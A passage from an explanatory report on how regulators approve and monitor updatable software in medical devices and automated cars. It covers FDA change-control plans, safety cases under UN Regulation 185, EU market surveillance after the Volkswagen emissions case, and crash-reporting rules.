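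The joint principles help a maker write one plan that three regulators will find familiar, but they do not make an authorisation in one country valid in another. A company selling the X-ray reader in all three countries may therefore be allowed to release a retrained version in the United States while it waits for permission elsewhere. Vehicle regulators solved this problem with mutual recognition, although the dispute over Tesla shows how reluctant countries can be to rely on one authority's judgement of learned software.

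### What nobody foresaw

One objection is that plans cover only changes the maker can foresee, while the most valuable improvements may come from methods or uses that nobody had thought of. A maker that wrote a plan in 2019 for software that reads chest X-rays could not have listed COVID-19. A general provision for new pneumonia images might still have allowed it to retrain the software on images from COVID-19 patients. But if the protocol required radiologists to decide who had pneumonia, using laboratory tests for the virus instead would have departed from the plan.

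Changes that a plan did not foresee can still go through an ordinary submission. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that a plan spares makers repeated reviews of routine changes. This should leave reviewers more time for the unusual ones. This arrangement suits a device with one narrow purpose, such as finding pneumonia, because much of its maintenance is predictable work like retraining and supporting new machines.

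The case for approving changes in advance is less convincing for a product that changes in surprising ways every few months. The FDA authorises a plan only for the version of the device it reviewed with that plan. If the maker makes a significant change outside the plan, its new submission must also re-establish the plan for the changed device. Frequent surprises would therefore require many of the reviews the plan was meant to avoid. A vaguer plan could cover more surprises, but the FDA would have less to check in advance.

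Even a change on the list can have effects that nobody expected. The description "retrain on more images" doesn't show which patients the new network will misread. An ordinary 510(k) review might miss those errors too, because the FDA would mostly be reading the maker's own test results. But a reviewer might at least ask why there were only 40 bedside cases, or why the maker had repeated a test. Under a plan, the reviewer has to think of those questions before the results exist.

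The FDA has practical reasons to approve changes in advance. By August 2025 its device centre had lost more than a fifth of its staff since the start of the Trump administration, according to a ProPublica analysis that The FDA Group summarised. But if one review covers ten releases, a reviewer's mistake affects all ten, so the agency needs confidence in the people who will run the tests. It must refuse a plan submitted with a premarket approval application if the company's manufacturing controls break the quality rules. For a 510(k), it may refuse for this reason only if the failure is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

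## Assessing the company and its safety argument

An authority that approves future changes in advance has to trust the company that will make and test them. It would need less trust if it could test the finished product conclusively, but tests can almost never be conclusive about rare and serious failures.

### What a clean test record proves

The earlier calculations for Tesla's test driving used an upper bound of about 3/*n* failures per kilometre after *n* kilometres without a failure. The same bound holds for separate trials. If a product fails in a share *p* of uses, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 emergency stops without a failure, a laboratory can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer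 than one stop in 100 would fail.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, or 443 million kilometres. Automated cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers on average. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. If one person died, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles. Dutch cars with FSD Supervised had driven 24 million kilometres by June 2026, about a twentieth of the distance required with no deaths.

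If a company replaced its driving software after 200 million clean miles, a strict statistician would start counting again from zero. A company that released a new version every month would need about 275,000 cars, each driving 1,000 miles, to complete a test of about 275 million miles before the next release. Those cars would have to belong to customers, so the test would expose the public to the risk it was meant to measure.

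What an update changed determines how many of the miles driven before it still count as evidence of safety. The company has to justify counting them with an engineering argument, and the authority has to decide whether to believe that argument.

### The FDA tries certifying developers

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot of "precertification", or Pre-Cert, for companies that make medical software. The agency would appraise a company once and then review its products more lightly, or not at all. Nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

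The planned programme had four parts, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* The FDA would appraise the company's "organizational excellence", decide whether a product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then check how the product performed in use. The maker of our X-ray reader, for instance, might have to show how quickly it investigates complaints and how often its updates introduce new faults. If the figures were good, the FDA would ask for less paperwork about the next version.

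The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes two tests of this idea. In the first, staff revisited products the FDA had already reviewed and considered how an appraisal summary could replace some of the usual software documents. Either a one-line statement that the company was precertified or a full report of the appraisal could work. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal themselves. This makes sense, because a two-page summary doesn't let a reviewer either accept a colleague's verdict or check the reasons for it.

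For the second test, participants with a new product would go through an ordinary De Novo review, and the FDA would compare the result with a decision based on a "mock" Pre-Cert package. This test ran into trouble for reasons that had little to do with software:

- Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency needs approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more organisations. The FDA therefore stopped at nine, and few of them had a suitable device.
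- A De Novo decision sets requirements for a whole type of device. Any requirements designed for the pilot would also have applied to later competitors that the FDA had never appraised.
- The FDA could not demand information beyond what the law already required. Participants volunteered a good deal more, but the agency struggled to turn such varied material into a repeatable method.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022. It concluded that the approach was not practical under existing law and that a new approach would need legislation. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* says at least one expert had warned early on that the agency lacked the authority.

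In *The FAA Software Precertification Pilot Program*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2022) complained that the report listed 250 indicators and metrics but had no key findings. That is a little harsh, since the reviewers' trouble with summaries is a finding. But the pilot did not show whether companies with good appraisals make safer software, and it had too few devices to do so. The nine companies in the pilot were also a poor sample because they were volunteers, and the bad companies that a certification scheme has to identify seldom volunteer.

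### Two UN texts and their legal status

Two WP.29 regulations combine an audit of the company with a review of the safety argument for each product. UN Regulation 185, under the 1958 Agreement, and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26), under the 1998 Agreement, share a technical basis. Both cover automated driving systems, meaning hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. These include driverless taxis and motorway systems that require a driver to be ready to take over.

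The texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, as Japan's representative told WP.29 in a session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A formula like the one for cut-ins in Regulation 157 is useful on a motorway, where few kinds of event matter, but a taxi in a city meets too many kinds for WP.29 to write a formula for each.

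WP.29 adopted both texts on 24 June 2026, but the votes had different legal effects. One vote established GTR 26 as a global technical regulation, which does not bind carmakers until a country puts it into national law.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026, so no authority could approve a car under it. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 60) do so, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, no earlier than the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in roughly a month, and some press reports said they were in force by late July, but neither was correct for Regulation 185.

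### Auditing the safety management system

A safety management system is the set of audited processes a company uses to find, reduce and monitor risk over a product's life. For an automated car, these processes include deciding who may approve a release, passing safety requirements on to suppliers and making sure a test driver's report of a near miss reaches the engineers who can fix the cause.

Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, part of the audit covers the company's safety policy. The authority or its technical service checks that the policy states principles and objectives, recognises the dangers of the work, sets out who is responsible for safety and explains how the company involves staff in a culture of safety.

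An auditor can confirm all of this from documents, which is also the method's weakness. One proposed edit would replace a sentence saying that "competence is expected to be actively developed and maintained through structured training" with text about whether training plans exist and are maintained. That is easier to audit, but a company with an excellent training plan can still have badly trained engineers.

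The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group in the United States, raised a related objection in its comments on the January 2026 draft of GTR 26. It argued that rules about processes set no minimum level of safety for the vehicle and depend heavily on the judgement of the people involved. This is true when the audit is used on its own, which is a reason to require a safety case as well.

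### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company makes an overall claim, explains why it follows from smaller claims, and supports each smaller claim with evidence. Under both UN texts, the overall claim is that the car is free of unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

Suppose a company wants approval for a robotaxi that drives in a city at up to 50 km/h. One of its smaller claims is that the car can stop for a pedestrian standing in its path 25 metres ahead at night. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 metres in the half second before its brakes act and another 16 metres while braking at 6 m/s². It needs 23 metres to stop, so the claim holds if the car detects the pedestrian in time.

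The company tests its cameras on 3,000 night-time encounters, and they detect every pedestrian. By the zero-failure bound, they could still miss one in 1,000. If the fleet has 100,000 such encounters a year, it could plausibly miss 100 pedestrians a year, which is unacceptable. So the company adds lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and the lidar also detects every pedestrian in the same test. The company argues that if each sensor misses at most one pedestrian in 1,000, both will miss the same one at most once in a million encounters.

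| Assumption | Pedestrians missed | Misses per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras alone | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Cameras and lidar, failing independently | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Lidar also misses one in ten of those the cameras miss | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |

Demonstrating a rate of one in a million directly would take 3 million encounters, a thousand times as many as the company needs with this argument. But the argument holds only if the sensors fail independently. Heavy rain can impair both, and even a modest overlap in their failures makes the combined rate a hundred times worse. The test provides no evidence about this overlap, because neither sensor missed anyone. A good assessor would ask for tests in the rain instead of accepting the multiplication, as a poor one might.

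### Compared with which driver?

The company must also show that its robotaxi drives as well as a competent and careful human driver. Regulation 157 offers two mathematical models of such a driver for a few motorway events. For Regulation 185, the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs allows the maker to compare the car with a reference driver or assess its behaviour in other ways, with no preferred method.

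The choice of which drivers to compare against can decide whether a vehicle counts as safe enough. If drivers in a city average 4 crashes per million kilometres, but those who are sober and paying attention average only 3, a robotaxi with 3.5 would be safer than the average driver but less safe than the careful one. The guidance asks makers to select and interpret their data on drivers appropriately, so the assessor has to check which group the company picked.

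The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says the standard cannot currently be measured and prefers to rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. That helps little, because someone would still have to decide how much risk is reasonable. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supports the comparison as a general idea but asks how regulators would measure it.

Some requirements in the January draft were absolute, including one that the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". The carmakers' group called this unachievable because sensors get blocked and a car cannot stop instantly. Whether the requirement can be met depends largely on what "cause" means. A robotaxi that someone hits from behind at a red light has not caused the crash, but it may have if it was hit because it braked hard for a plastic bag.

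Definitions can also affect what a safety argument must cover. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Others pointed out that the draft already listed animal behaviour among the things a car should handle, and wondered whether the car would have to respond to insects. They left the matter for a later meeting.

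### Simulation, track and road

Because serious events are rare on real roads, a company will look for many of them in simulation. A million simulated night crossings without a collision would put the failure rate below three in a million, but only for the simulated car on the simulated street. If the simulator leaves out the reflections on wet asphalt, no number of runs will reveal a fault that those reflections trigger.

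The UN texts therefore require the maker to show that its simulator is credible. The maker can check this by repeating real track tests in the simulator. If the real robotaxi stops in 23 metres and the simulated one in 20, the maker cannot use the simulator to test close calls until it has corrected the simulated brakes.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that the draft even asked about the qualifications of individual staff who work on the simulation. It wanted assessors to consider only whether the results were reliable. That is the better check when the results can be compared with a real test. But makers use simulation mostly for events they cannot stage, such as a pile-up in fog, and for those the assessor can examine little besides the methods and the people.

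Track tests are more realistic than simulation and let the tester control what happens. Tests on public roads show how the car behaves around people who do unexpected things, but dangerous events may not occur while an assessor is on board. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) explains that the maker has to combine all three methods because no single one is sufficient.

The authority may also run its own tests to confirm the maker's results. The January draft of GTR 26 made these tests optional for each country, and the carmakers' group complained that the text did not define the test scenarios precisely. Some vagueness is useful, though, because it stops makers from tuning their cars to the test.

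### Who judges the argument

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, while an assessor designated by each country reviews it under GTR 26. Approvals under Regulation 185 will be valid in the other countries that apply it. Switzerland asked whether the paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept an approval granted elsewhere. Britain answered that it applied only to the authority that grants the approval.

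Most countries will therefore accept a safety case that their own experts have not examined. Like the FDA reviewer with the one-line statement, they will have to trust the appraisal or do without it. The maker can also choose which authority to apply to, and has reason to prefer a lenient one.

The dispute over Tesla suggests how this could go wrong. Other countries could withhold recognition of the Dutch approval until Tesla changed the system, but a country that applies Regulation 185 would have to accept an approval at once and could ban sales only if it found cars that did not conform.

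In the United States, makers certify their own vehicles, and the carmakers' group says NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical staff to approve safety cases before sale. The agency is revising its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency is taking comments until July 2027. China is writing a binding national rule based on GTR 26 but with more detailed requirements.

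The January draft also called for an independent review of the safety case but did not specify whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wanted to allow internal reviewers from a separate part of the organisation, because outsiders are scarce and would see trade secrets. It also asked who would be liable if a reviewer approved a safety case and the car then proved unsafe. If the United States adopts safety cases, Consumer Reports wants the government or independent experts to check them so that they do not become "unreviewed self-attestations".

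### What happens after an update

A company has to keep its safety case valid as the software changes, and doing so can help it work out what to test again. Suppose our robotaxi company replaces the neural network that processes the camera images. The evidence about braking distances still applies because the brakes are the same, but the company has to repeat the 3,000 encounters with the new network.

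The maker should also reconsider whether the sensors fail independently. If engineers used lidar readings to label pedestrians in the new training images, the network may have learned to miss the same people that the lidar misses. The cameras might then score better in every camera-only test while adding less protection to the car as a whole. The maker could easily overlook this if it only checked whether the old test results still applied. The method works less well for end-to-end systems, which have few separate parts to reason about because a single network does everything.

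The drafters of Regulation 185 seem to have postponed the harder question of when the authority has to see the revised argument. A list of subjects from spring 2026, reported by GlobalAutoRegs, includes "system updates and thresholds" as future work. Until the drafters decide, authorities will probably have to rely on the general rules for extensions and on the carmaker's own check under Regulation 156.

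A safety case can also become outdated when the software stays the same. If the robotaxi company extends its service to a district with trams, the safety case needs new claims about trams. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked for a way to make small changes of this kind without full recertification. It also warned that heavy documentation can freeze a design and slow improvements. This concern is fair if each minor correction means revising hundreds of pages, but a company that cannot identify which pages an update affects probably does not understand the update well enough to release it.

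### The EU's rules for driverless vehicles

The EU has had its own version of this approach since September 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lets authorities approve fully automated vehicles for three uses: carrying people or goods within a set area, driving a set route between two hubs, and parking themselves. Such systems were considered too complex for tests alone, so the regulation adds an audit of the safety management system, an assessment of the maker's safety concept and checks on its simulation tools. It also provides for a software identifier like those under Regulation 156.

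| | UN Regulation 185 | GTR 26 | Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any that perform the whole driving task | Any that perform the whole driving task | Driverless vehicles in three uses |
| Who assesses them | Approval authority or technical service | Each country decides | Approval authority or technical service |
| Status in early December 2026 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Established, but needs national law to bind makers | In force, last amended in March 2026 |

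The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that this regulation and Regulation 157 both treat safety as relative. On its own, this definition would allow a shuttle to be worse than a human driver at noticing cyclists if it were sufficiently better at everything else, because it covers only overall risk.

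Until March 2026, makers could use the scheme only for small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year in the EU. Such a cap limits the harm if an assessor accepts a bad argument, but it also limits how much anyone can learn from experience. If 1,500 shuttles each drove 50,000 kilometres a year, they would cover 75 million kilometres a year in total and take almost six years to reach Kalra and Paddock's distance.

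The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made it possible to approve unlimited numbers of cars for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The limit still applies to the other two uses. A self-parking car may go no faster than 30 km/h, from which it can stop within about 10 metres. It must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path, which would be unrealistic to require on a motorway.

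The amendment lists concrete tests. For example, testers place an object behind a curve or just past the top of a downward ramp, and the car has to stop for it. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can ask for additional scenarios. But the maker declares the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect, and the tests use an object of that size. If a maker declares a child one metre tall, the standard tests will not show what happens when a toddler crawls out from between two cars, so an alert authority would ask for that test as well.

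The amendment also makes carmakers responsible, through contracts or similar arrangements, for their suppliers' safety processes. This is sensible because carmakers often buy their driving software from other firms. In October 2026, Britain raised a different solution for Regulation 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, so that one audit of the supplier would serve several carmakers. Britain acknowledged in its paper that a supplier might then withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

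### Can authorities judge the argument?

Rules based on a safety case can cover many products, whereas the detailed requirements of Regulation 157 are tied to one. Under Regulation 185, the same procedure can apply to a motorway lorry and a city taxi, and a company can choose its sensors and software as long as it can defend its choices. If a better method of detecting pedestrians appears next year, a maker can use it without waiting for an amendment to the regulation.

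Approvals based on a safety case depend much more on the assessor's skill. In September 2026, Britain pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and some assessment provisions have no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries have since set up workshops to compare how they apply the rules, and WP.29's working party submitted a guidance document in November. Even so, two authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions, with no pass mark to show which was wrong.

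The Alliance for Automotive Innovation went further and claimed that no jurisdiction had the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the January draft required. The group has an interest in saying so, because it wants American regulators to audit documents instead of approving cars before sale. But its claim has some support. The RDW, the Dutch authority, needed more than 18 months for one driver-assistance system with a human supervisor, and few authorities have its resources.

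A shortage of experts is a weak argument for dropping the review, though. An authority that cannot judge a safety case before sale will not judge it much better in a routine audit afterwards. After a crash it would know which claim had failed, but somebody would already have been hurt. Until there are more assessors, regulators could limit the number of vehicles, as the EU does for driverless shuttles, or begin with simple settings such as car parks.

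The risk of lawsuits also discourages candour. A safety case is most useful when the company writes down its doubts, such as a suspicion that both sensors do badly in heavy rain. In the United States, people who sue after a crash could obtain that document, and the carmakers' group wants to prevent its use as an admission. This would encourage engineers to be frank, but it could also deprive injured people of their best evidence.

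Finally, assessors may become too close to the company. In *ADAS L2 developments*, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), who work at the RDW, describe how it assesses driver-assistance systems that need exemptions. The RDW examines the company's safety management, safety concept and simulation tool, tests the car on track and road, and reviews the safety concept again at the end. They recommend that the authority, the technical service and the maker collaborate closely from as early as possible. Otherwise, the assessors might never understand the system. But people who have spent a year and a half helping a company improve its argument may find it hard to reject the result. An authority could ask a second team that had no part in the earlier work to read the finished safety case. Judging by the FDA's pilot, that team would need the whole document, because a summary would only raise more questions.

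## Checking products after approval

An assessor sees only how a product behaves during the assessment. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that controlled emissions properly in laboratory tests but allowed far more pollution on the road. A university team found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the EU rewrote much of its approval law afterwards.

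### How Volkswagen passed the test

In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, invited bids for a study of diesel cars on American roads. Road measurements in Europe had shown more nitrogen oxides (NOx) than expected, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), West Virginia University's emissions research centre. The centre did the work in spring 2013. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports on three cars.

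The team fitted the cars with portable equipment to measure their exhaust on the road. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes tests on set routes in California and, for one car, a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested on rollers in a state laboratory.

Two Volkswagens met the American NOx standard in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car tested, a BMW, mostly met the standard on the road too, so neither the equipment nor diesel engines in general could explain the Volkswagens' high emissions.

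The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later explained in its notice of violation how the software recognised a test. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the running time and the air pressure. In a test, the car runs on rollers at prescribed speeds and the steering wheel hardly moves. When the inputs matched a test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and otherwise it cut them back.

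Type approval missed this even though the usual steps went as planned. The sample car met the emissions limit when driven through a fixed, published pattern of speeds, and the production cars matched the sample, including its software. If a conformity inspector had tested another car in the laboratory, it would have passed too. American emissions rules, unlike American safety rules, require a government certificate before sale, but the EPA's certification tests had the same weakness.

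Volkswagen first tried to repair the cars with a software update. In December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars in the United States and told regulators that the update would fix their excess emissions. California tested the updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted in its 2017 plea agreement that employees had also used updates to make the software better at recognising when a car was being tested.

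Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California regulators on 3 September 2015 that its cars had illegal software, almost 16 months after West Virginia University's report. The regulators had questioned the company about its existing cars for a year without getting this explanation. They got it after the EPA and California threatened to withhold certificates for the 2016 models. ICCT's *Real-world versus type-approval NOx and CO2 emissions from diesel cars in Europe* (2017) puts the number of American cars with the software at 590,000.

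### Testing on the road

An EU working group was already preparing on-road tests for type approval before the Volkswagen scandal, and its members supplied most of the European data for ICCT (2014). That study analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometres, and found average NOx emissions about seven times the limit in Euro 6, the EU's emission standard. The gap therefore extended well beyond Volkswagen, though a large gap does not prove that a maker cheated.

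Since September 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass an emissions test during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on public roads, divided between town, country and motorway. The limit for this test is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor. The laboratory limit for NOx from diesel cars is 80 mg/km.

| New types from | Conformity factor | Limit on the road |
|---|---|---|
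| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

Portable equipment is less accurate than a laboratory, which justifies some allowance. But measurement error explained only part of the first allowance, and the rest gave carmakers time to redesign their engines. A diesel car approved in 2018 could legally emit more than twice the laboratory limit on its road test.

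The road test is useful mainly because it is hard to predict. Traffic, hills and weather differ on every drive, so software cannot recognise the test from a known pattern of speeds. The test covers only a few cars for a couple of hours, which is enough for NOx because it can be measured every second. A rare driving error would very probably not occur in that time.

### Market surveillance in the EU

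The European Commission (2016) acknowledged harsh criticism of type approval when it proposed a reform after the Volkswagen discovery. The proposal became Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which also contains the Article 39 exemption Tesla used. According to its recitals, an assessment of the older law had found that market surveillance was needed to complement type approval (European Union).

National authorities must now test cars already on the market. Each year they must carry out at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year, with a minimum of five. A country with 2.8 million registrations must carry out at least 70. That is a modest number for all makes and models, but a manufacturer cannot know which cars the authority will pick.

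The larger change is that any EU country can now act against non-compliant vehicles on its territory without waiting for the approving authority, according to legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*. Previously, only the authority that had approved a car could order a recall or impose penalties, as Just Auto's *EU regulation on vehicle approval starts* explains. If that authority was slow or friendly to its national industry, other countries' authorities could do little.

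The Commission can run its own tests and order recalls across the EU. It can also fine a manufacturer or importer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle (Council of the EU's *Approval and market surveillance for cars*). According to a European Parliament summary, the law also penalises technical services that falsify test results and provides for evaluations of the approval authorities.

These powers are strongest when the rule is clear. An inspector can compare measured emissions of 600 mg/km with a limit of 168 mg/km. But if a car brakes a little late for cyclists after an update, the inspector first has to show that this breaks a rule.

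### What a maker reports about driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 (2024 text, EUR-Lex), which covers driver assistance systems such as Tesla's, requires manufacturers to run a monitoring programme. The programme collects evidence of safety from cars in use and checks whether the earlier audit of the company's safety management was right. The regulation counts this monitoring as part of the system's validation, alongside track and road tests.

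Suppose a car with hands-off driving hits a cyclist. The maker owes the approval authority three kinds of report.

| Report | When | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notification | As soon as practical after the maker learns of the crash | Basic facts such as time, place and type of accident |
| Short-term report | As soon as possible after an investigation | Whether the crash was related to the system and, if the system was a likely cause, any planned changes to its design |
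| Periodic report | At least once a year | Crashes, distance driven, failures, drivers who did not respond, and use above the detected speed limit |

The duty to notify applies if the system was on when the crash happened or in the five seconds before it. If the investigation shows that the maker must change something, the authority has to tell all the other approval authorities. A crash in Rotterdam can therefore lead to a warning to the Estonian authority, which may have relied entirely on the Dutch assessment.

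The yearly report includes the percentage of distance that drivers covered with their set speed above the limit the system detected. For Tesla's system, this figure would have helped other countries judge the disputed 50 per cent speed offset by showing how often drivers used it. If the system changed significantly during the year, the maker must also give separate figures for the changes, so that good results from a later version do not hide problems in an earlier one.

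The regulation does not specify a number of days for the first two reports, and the maker decides whether its own system was a likely cause. Even an honest maker may be unable to determine this for an end-to-end system like Tesla's. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan told WP.29's drafters in October 2026 that errors in such systems are hard to reproduce or trace to a root cause.

### Monitoring under Regulation 185

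UN Regulation 185, the automated driving rule that is still open to objections, relies on monitoring even more, because its safety case rests partly on predictions. If a robotaxi company claims that its sensors miss at most one pedestrian in a million, the main way to check that is through experience on the road.

Manufacturers will have to report "critical" and "significant" occurrences, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes for the parallel global rule. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of GID for post-deployment provisions, including ISMR* reports that the drafters had agreed on guidance for short-term and periodic report templates, on confidentiality, and on when an event that triggers a car's crash recorder counts as critical. They were still working on examples of reportable events and on ways to measure driving outside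 the conditions a system was designed for.

Reports should also lead to improvements. The guidance links the monitoring of occurrences to analysis and system updates, but in April 2026 the Commission proposed removing the word "expected" from it to avoid implying an obligation (GlobalAutoRegs' *Change to the explanation on reportable occurrences* (2026)). The change makes legal sense because guidance cannot create duties, and it means that an authority that wants a particular fix will have to base its demand on the regulation itself.

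### Who can withdraw an approval

Under Regulation 171, the authority that granted an approval may withdraw it, and must notify the other countries if it does. One ground for withdrawal is failure to comply with the paragraph on validation. That paragraph includes monitoring, so on a literal reading, a maker that neglects monitoring could lose its approval even if its cars have not crashed.

Under Regulation 185, too, only the authority that granted the approval has the powers of an approval authority. Other countries can ban sales of cars that do not conform, as under any UN Regulation, and EU members also have the surveillance powers described above.

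Withdrawing an approval mainly stops the sale of new cars. Removing a function from cars that people already own requires a recall or another update.

### Warning signs before a crash

Serious crashes are so rare that a regulator who counts them may wait years to learn whether a vehicle is safe. WP.29's drafters are therefore interested in leading indicators, which measure risky behaviour such as following too closely.

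In a presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission described to them a test of such indicators in October 2026. The data came from SHRP2, a large American study that recorded ordinary people driving, and included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The researchers checked how well each indicator could tell crashes from normal driving.

Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, scored 0.883 on "area under the curve". This means it indicates more risk for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5. Time to collision, the measure used in the cut-in rule of Regulation 157, scored 0.832. One possible reason for the lower score is that time to collision has no value when the gap is not closing, even if a car is following two metres behind another and would be in danger if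 the car ahead braked.

An indicator with a score of 0.883 is not accurate enough to judge a single event. If its values follow bell curves of equal width for crashes and for normal driving, a threshold that catches 80 per cent of crashes also flags 20 per cent of normal driving. With one crash in every 100,000 stretches of driving, almost every alarm would be false.

Indicators are more useful for comparing a whole fleet before and after an update. Suppose a fleet drives 24 million kilometres with each version. The old version crashes once per 10 million kilometres and has 3.75 near-crashes for every crash, the ratio in the Commission's dataset. The update doubles both rates. The regulator sets an alarm for each rate that would go off about 4 per cent of the time if nothing had changed.

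| Event | Expected with old version | Expected with new version | Alarm at | Chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6 or more | 35% |
| Near-crashes | 9 | 18 | 15 or more | 79% |

The regulator would probably miss the doubling if it counted crashes and notice it if it counted near-crashes, provided that the two rise together. A car usually measures near-crashes with the same sensors it uses to drive, so if its software fails to detect a pedestrian, it may also fail to record the near-crash. The Commission's data also came from human drivers, whose crashes often begin with inattention. Automated cars may crash for reasons that these indicators do not show. The Commission plans to test the indicators on more datasets and collect data on the road.

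### The American crash reporting order

NHTSA, the American road safety agency, does not approve cars before sale, so it needs to learn about problems quickly. In 2021 it began ordering companies to report crashes involving automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect that June and runs until April 2028.

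A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and most lesser crashes go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Companies must report allegations without waiting to verify them. A company that fails to report properly can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

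| | UN Regulation 171 | NHTSA's order, for Level 2 systems |
|---|---|---|
| System was on | At the time or up to 5 seconds before | At the time or up to 30 seconds before |
| First report | As soon as practical | Within five days |
| Distance driven | Reported yearly | Not reported |
| Software changes | Separate figures for significant changes | Version named in each crash report |
| Who sees the reports | The approval authority | NHTSA, which publishes them with redactions |

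The difference between 5 and 30 seconds matters when a driver takes over in an emergency. If the driver takes over ten seconds before hitting a barrier, the American order covers the crash but the UN notification duty does not. NHTSA says that 30 seconds allows for the handover and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains why the agency decided in May 2026 to keep its crash-reporting order unchanged. The order named 106 companies, and NHTSA expected about 3,700 Level 2 crash reports and 5,400 automated driving crashes a year. Commenters had asked the agency to require near-miss reports, mileage data and independent verification. NHTSA replied that all three would add to the companies' burden and that verification would also delay reports. It said the order provides early warnings that help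 it decide what to investigate, and that it can request more information once it investigates. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

This is a reasonable design for finding defects, but the data are unsuitable for comparing companies, which is how people often want to use them. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. If one learns of 95 through its cars' data connection and the other learns of 30 through complaints, the first will look about three times as dangerous.

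It is also hard to tell from the data what effect an update had. Companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the automation system, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting* objects to these redactions. Without the version, outside researchers cannot tell whether crashes rose after a release, and even with it they could not calculate a crash rate without mileage. Consumer Reports had already complained in 2025 that the new order did little about underreporting (*Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*).

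### Recalls by software update

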